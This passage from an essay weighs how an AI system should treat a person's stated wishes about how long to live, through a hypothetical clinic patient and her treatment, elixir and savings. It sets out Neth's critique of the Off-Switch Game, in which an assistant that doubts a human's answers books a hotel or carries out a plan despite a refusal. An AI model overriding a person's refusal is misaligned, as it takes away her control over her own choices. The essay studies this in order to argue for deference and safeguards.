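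They suggest a system that compares two possible futures only if the user's instructions change in the same ways and at the same times in both. It would still try to do well whatever Marta told it to do. But it would have no preference between a future in which she tells it to stop at a hundred and one in which she never does, and so no reason to push her toward either. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

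### Asking, and waiting for an answer

Some researchers hope that a system that is unsure what people want will ask them, even if no rule requires it to. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this idea in 2017 as the Off-Switch Game. A robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let a human approve or reject it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she will refuse and get 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

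Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is never worse than acting alone, provided that the human approves exactly those actions that are good for her. Neth objects that people sometimes give misleading answers, because they misspeak, lie or deceive themselves. Suppose that Rob is now more confident that Alice will like the hotel, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If there is a chance *e* that her answer is the opposite of what she wants, asking is worth:

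0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*

Once *e* is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking the hotel without asking Alice. At 2 percent, Rob would book it even after hearing her refuse. Rob would then be about 84 percent sure that she didn't want the hotel, but she would gain 45 on average if she did want it and lose only 5 if she didn't.

Marta may have answered carelessly when she said "no" to living forever. If the system believed that an endless life would be immensely valuable to her, even a tiny chance that she was mistaken could outweigh her refusal. Capping the value that the system assigns to an endless life would make it less likely to override her, but would not always prevent it.

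Neth's second objection is that some systems might avoid the information. The proof assumes that a system maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can avoid learning more, because new evidence may mislead it. Neth concludes only that uncertainty about people's wishes doesn't guarantee that a system will defer to them, not that deferring is a bad idea. In his example, a confident system might, without asking, carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Designers could forbid a system to give anyone the elixir without consent. That rule would protect Marta whatever the system calculated.

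Asking for Marta's consent doesn't give her knowledge she lacks. Armstrong told AXRP that asking a human is a practical stopgap for current systems but ultimately won't be enough. At 85, Marta can say whether she wants to reach 86, but she can only guess whether she would want to reach 300. She might guess better at 150, so waiting would be useful if something kept her alive until then.

### Renewing the offer

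The clinic's yearly offer requires the system to know less about Marta than any plan for her whole life would. It needs to know only whether she wants the next year, and she can tell it. She could accept every year without wanting to live forever, as Moore's reply to Nagel implies, and a system that only renews the offer never has to assume otherwise. The policy also addresses both sides of Williams's dilemma, because she can stop if she becomes bored, and if her desires change completely, she will decide about each year based on the desires she has then.

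A refusal is final, so Marta could still die because of temporary despair. The clinic could reduce this risk by asking her six months before her birthday and requiring her to confirm any refusal on the day. If the risk were one in 100 each year and her moods on the two dates were unrelated, confirmation would reduce it to one in 10,000. Depression can last longer than six months, so the real improvement would be smaller.

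### A treatment, an elixir and a fund

The policies lead to different actions in Marta's three decisions.

| Policy | Yearly treatment | Elixir | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the simplest pattern | Renews it automatically | Gives it to her | Budgets for an endless life |
| Stay within the judged range | Provides it at familiar ages | Has nothing to do with it | Budgets for a normal lifespan |
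| Ask or wait | Follows her answer | Withholds it until she is sure | Asks how long she expects to live |
| Renew the offer | Offers one more year | Offers it again each year until she accepts | Sets a new budget each year |

Renewing the offer suits the treatment because saying yes commits Marta to only one year. The elixir can't be taken a year at a time, and offering it every birthday until she accepted would not be a fair way to keep the question open. Suppose that on each birthday there were a 1 percent chance that she would be in a mood to accept and would later regret it. The chance that she would take it within a century is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Repeated offers favor whichever answer is final, which is death for the treatment and endless life for the elixir.

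Armstrong's caution is a clear reason to choose the treatment over the elixir while the clinic stays open. The treatment is a good compromise because Marta can keep going if she loves life and stop if she doesn't. If the clinic were about to close, she would have to choose between the elixir and dying at around a hundred. The elixir might be the best possible outcome on one account of her wishes and the worst on another, with nothing in between. The system could tell her what it knew and leave the decision to her, but waiting for better evidence would mean letting her die.

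Her budget does allow a compromise. Suppose her savings earn 3 percent a year after inflation. If she plans to stop at a hundred, she can spend about $83,800 a year. Making the money last until she is three hundred would limit her to about $30,050 a year, and making it last forever would limit her to $30,000. So the system hardly needs to know whether she wants to live to three hundred or forever. It matters much more whether she will stop at a hundred, as she says, or carry on, as her record suggests.

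Asking her again each year doesn't settle this, because the system can revise the budget but can't recover money she has already spent. If she says on every birthday that a hundred will be enough, and the system budgets accordingly, she will turn a hundred with no money left. She may then accept another year, as she always has. If the system budgets for an endless life and she does stop at a hundred, she will have lived on 36 percent of what she could have spent and left the whole million behind. A budget of $45,000 would last until she was about 122. That is a reasonable compromise, but the system can choose it only by judging how likely she is to go on.

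The problem would be worse if her money earned no return above inflation. She could spend about $66,700 a year until age 100 or $4,650 a year until age 300, and no fixed annual budget would last forever.

### What caution costs

Evidence about life at three hundred can come only from people who reach that age. If an AI system waited for that evidence before helping anyone live that long, it would wait forever, and people who would have welcomed the extra centuries would die. Some people who tell pollsters they want to live forever might change their minds later, but they could never find out if the system withheld treatment.

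The range of judged cases can grow, though. If some people chose to live to 130, a system could learn from their experience before helping others go further. This would still be enumerative induction, but each prediction would go only slightly beyond the evidence, and the next group's experience could correct it. The process would be slow, because even the first healthy hundred-year-olds to take a yearly treatment would not reach three hundred for another two centuries.

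Asking has a different problem, because a question can change the answer. Neth mentions that Rob's proposal might alter Alice's preferences but sets that complication aside. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, and that a system that serves only their current preferences may end up shifting those preferences. Marta might answer differently if the clinic asked when she wanted to stop instead of whether she wanted to continue. After fifteen treatments, she might also see accepting another year as normal. The system could try several wordings and check whether her answer stayed the same. If it didn't, she probably had no settled preference.

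Keeping options open also favors people who want to decide later over people who value commitment. Someone who sees a life as something to complete might prefer to fix its length and plan for it. Dumbledore is willing to accept death when its time comes, but that would be difficult under a yearly offer of treatment, because there would be no set time if a clinic could always give him another year. Each year he would have to choose between taking the treatment and dying.

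### What Anthropic has published

AI developers already have to decide how much weight a system should give to what people ask for now and how much to their longer-term interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training but acknowledges that a model's behavior may not always match it.

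Askell and colleagues ask Claude to pay attention to a user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the deeper goals behind them. They also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give appropriate weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but shouldn't ask more questions than necessary during simple tasks.

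In a passage about relying on Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Reflection here concerns only whether a person would approve of a particular kind of help, which is much more limited than Yudkowsky's question of what they would want after fifty years of thought.

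Askell and colleagues write that if someone decides to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. They also say Claude should weigh a harm partly by how reversible it is, and they don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks. Because failing to help usually has downsides too, they don't treat refusing as automatically safe.

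Although these passages don't discuss how long anyone should live, they apply easily to the yearly treatment, because Marta would be deciding about her own life and could decide differently next year. The elixir is harder because the decision is still hers but could harm her irreversibly. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, so a model would have to weigh her right to choose against the chance that she would regret her choice forever.
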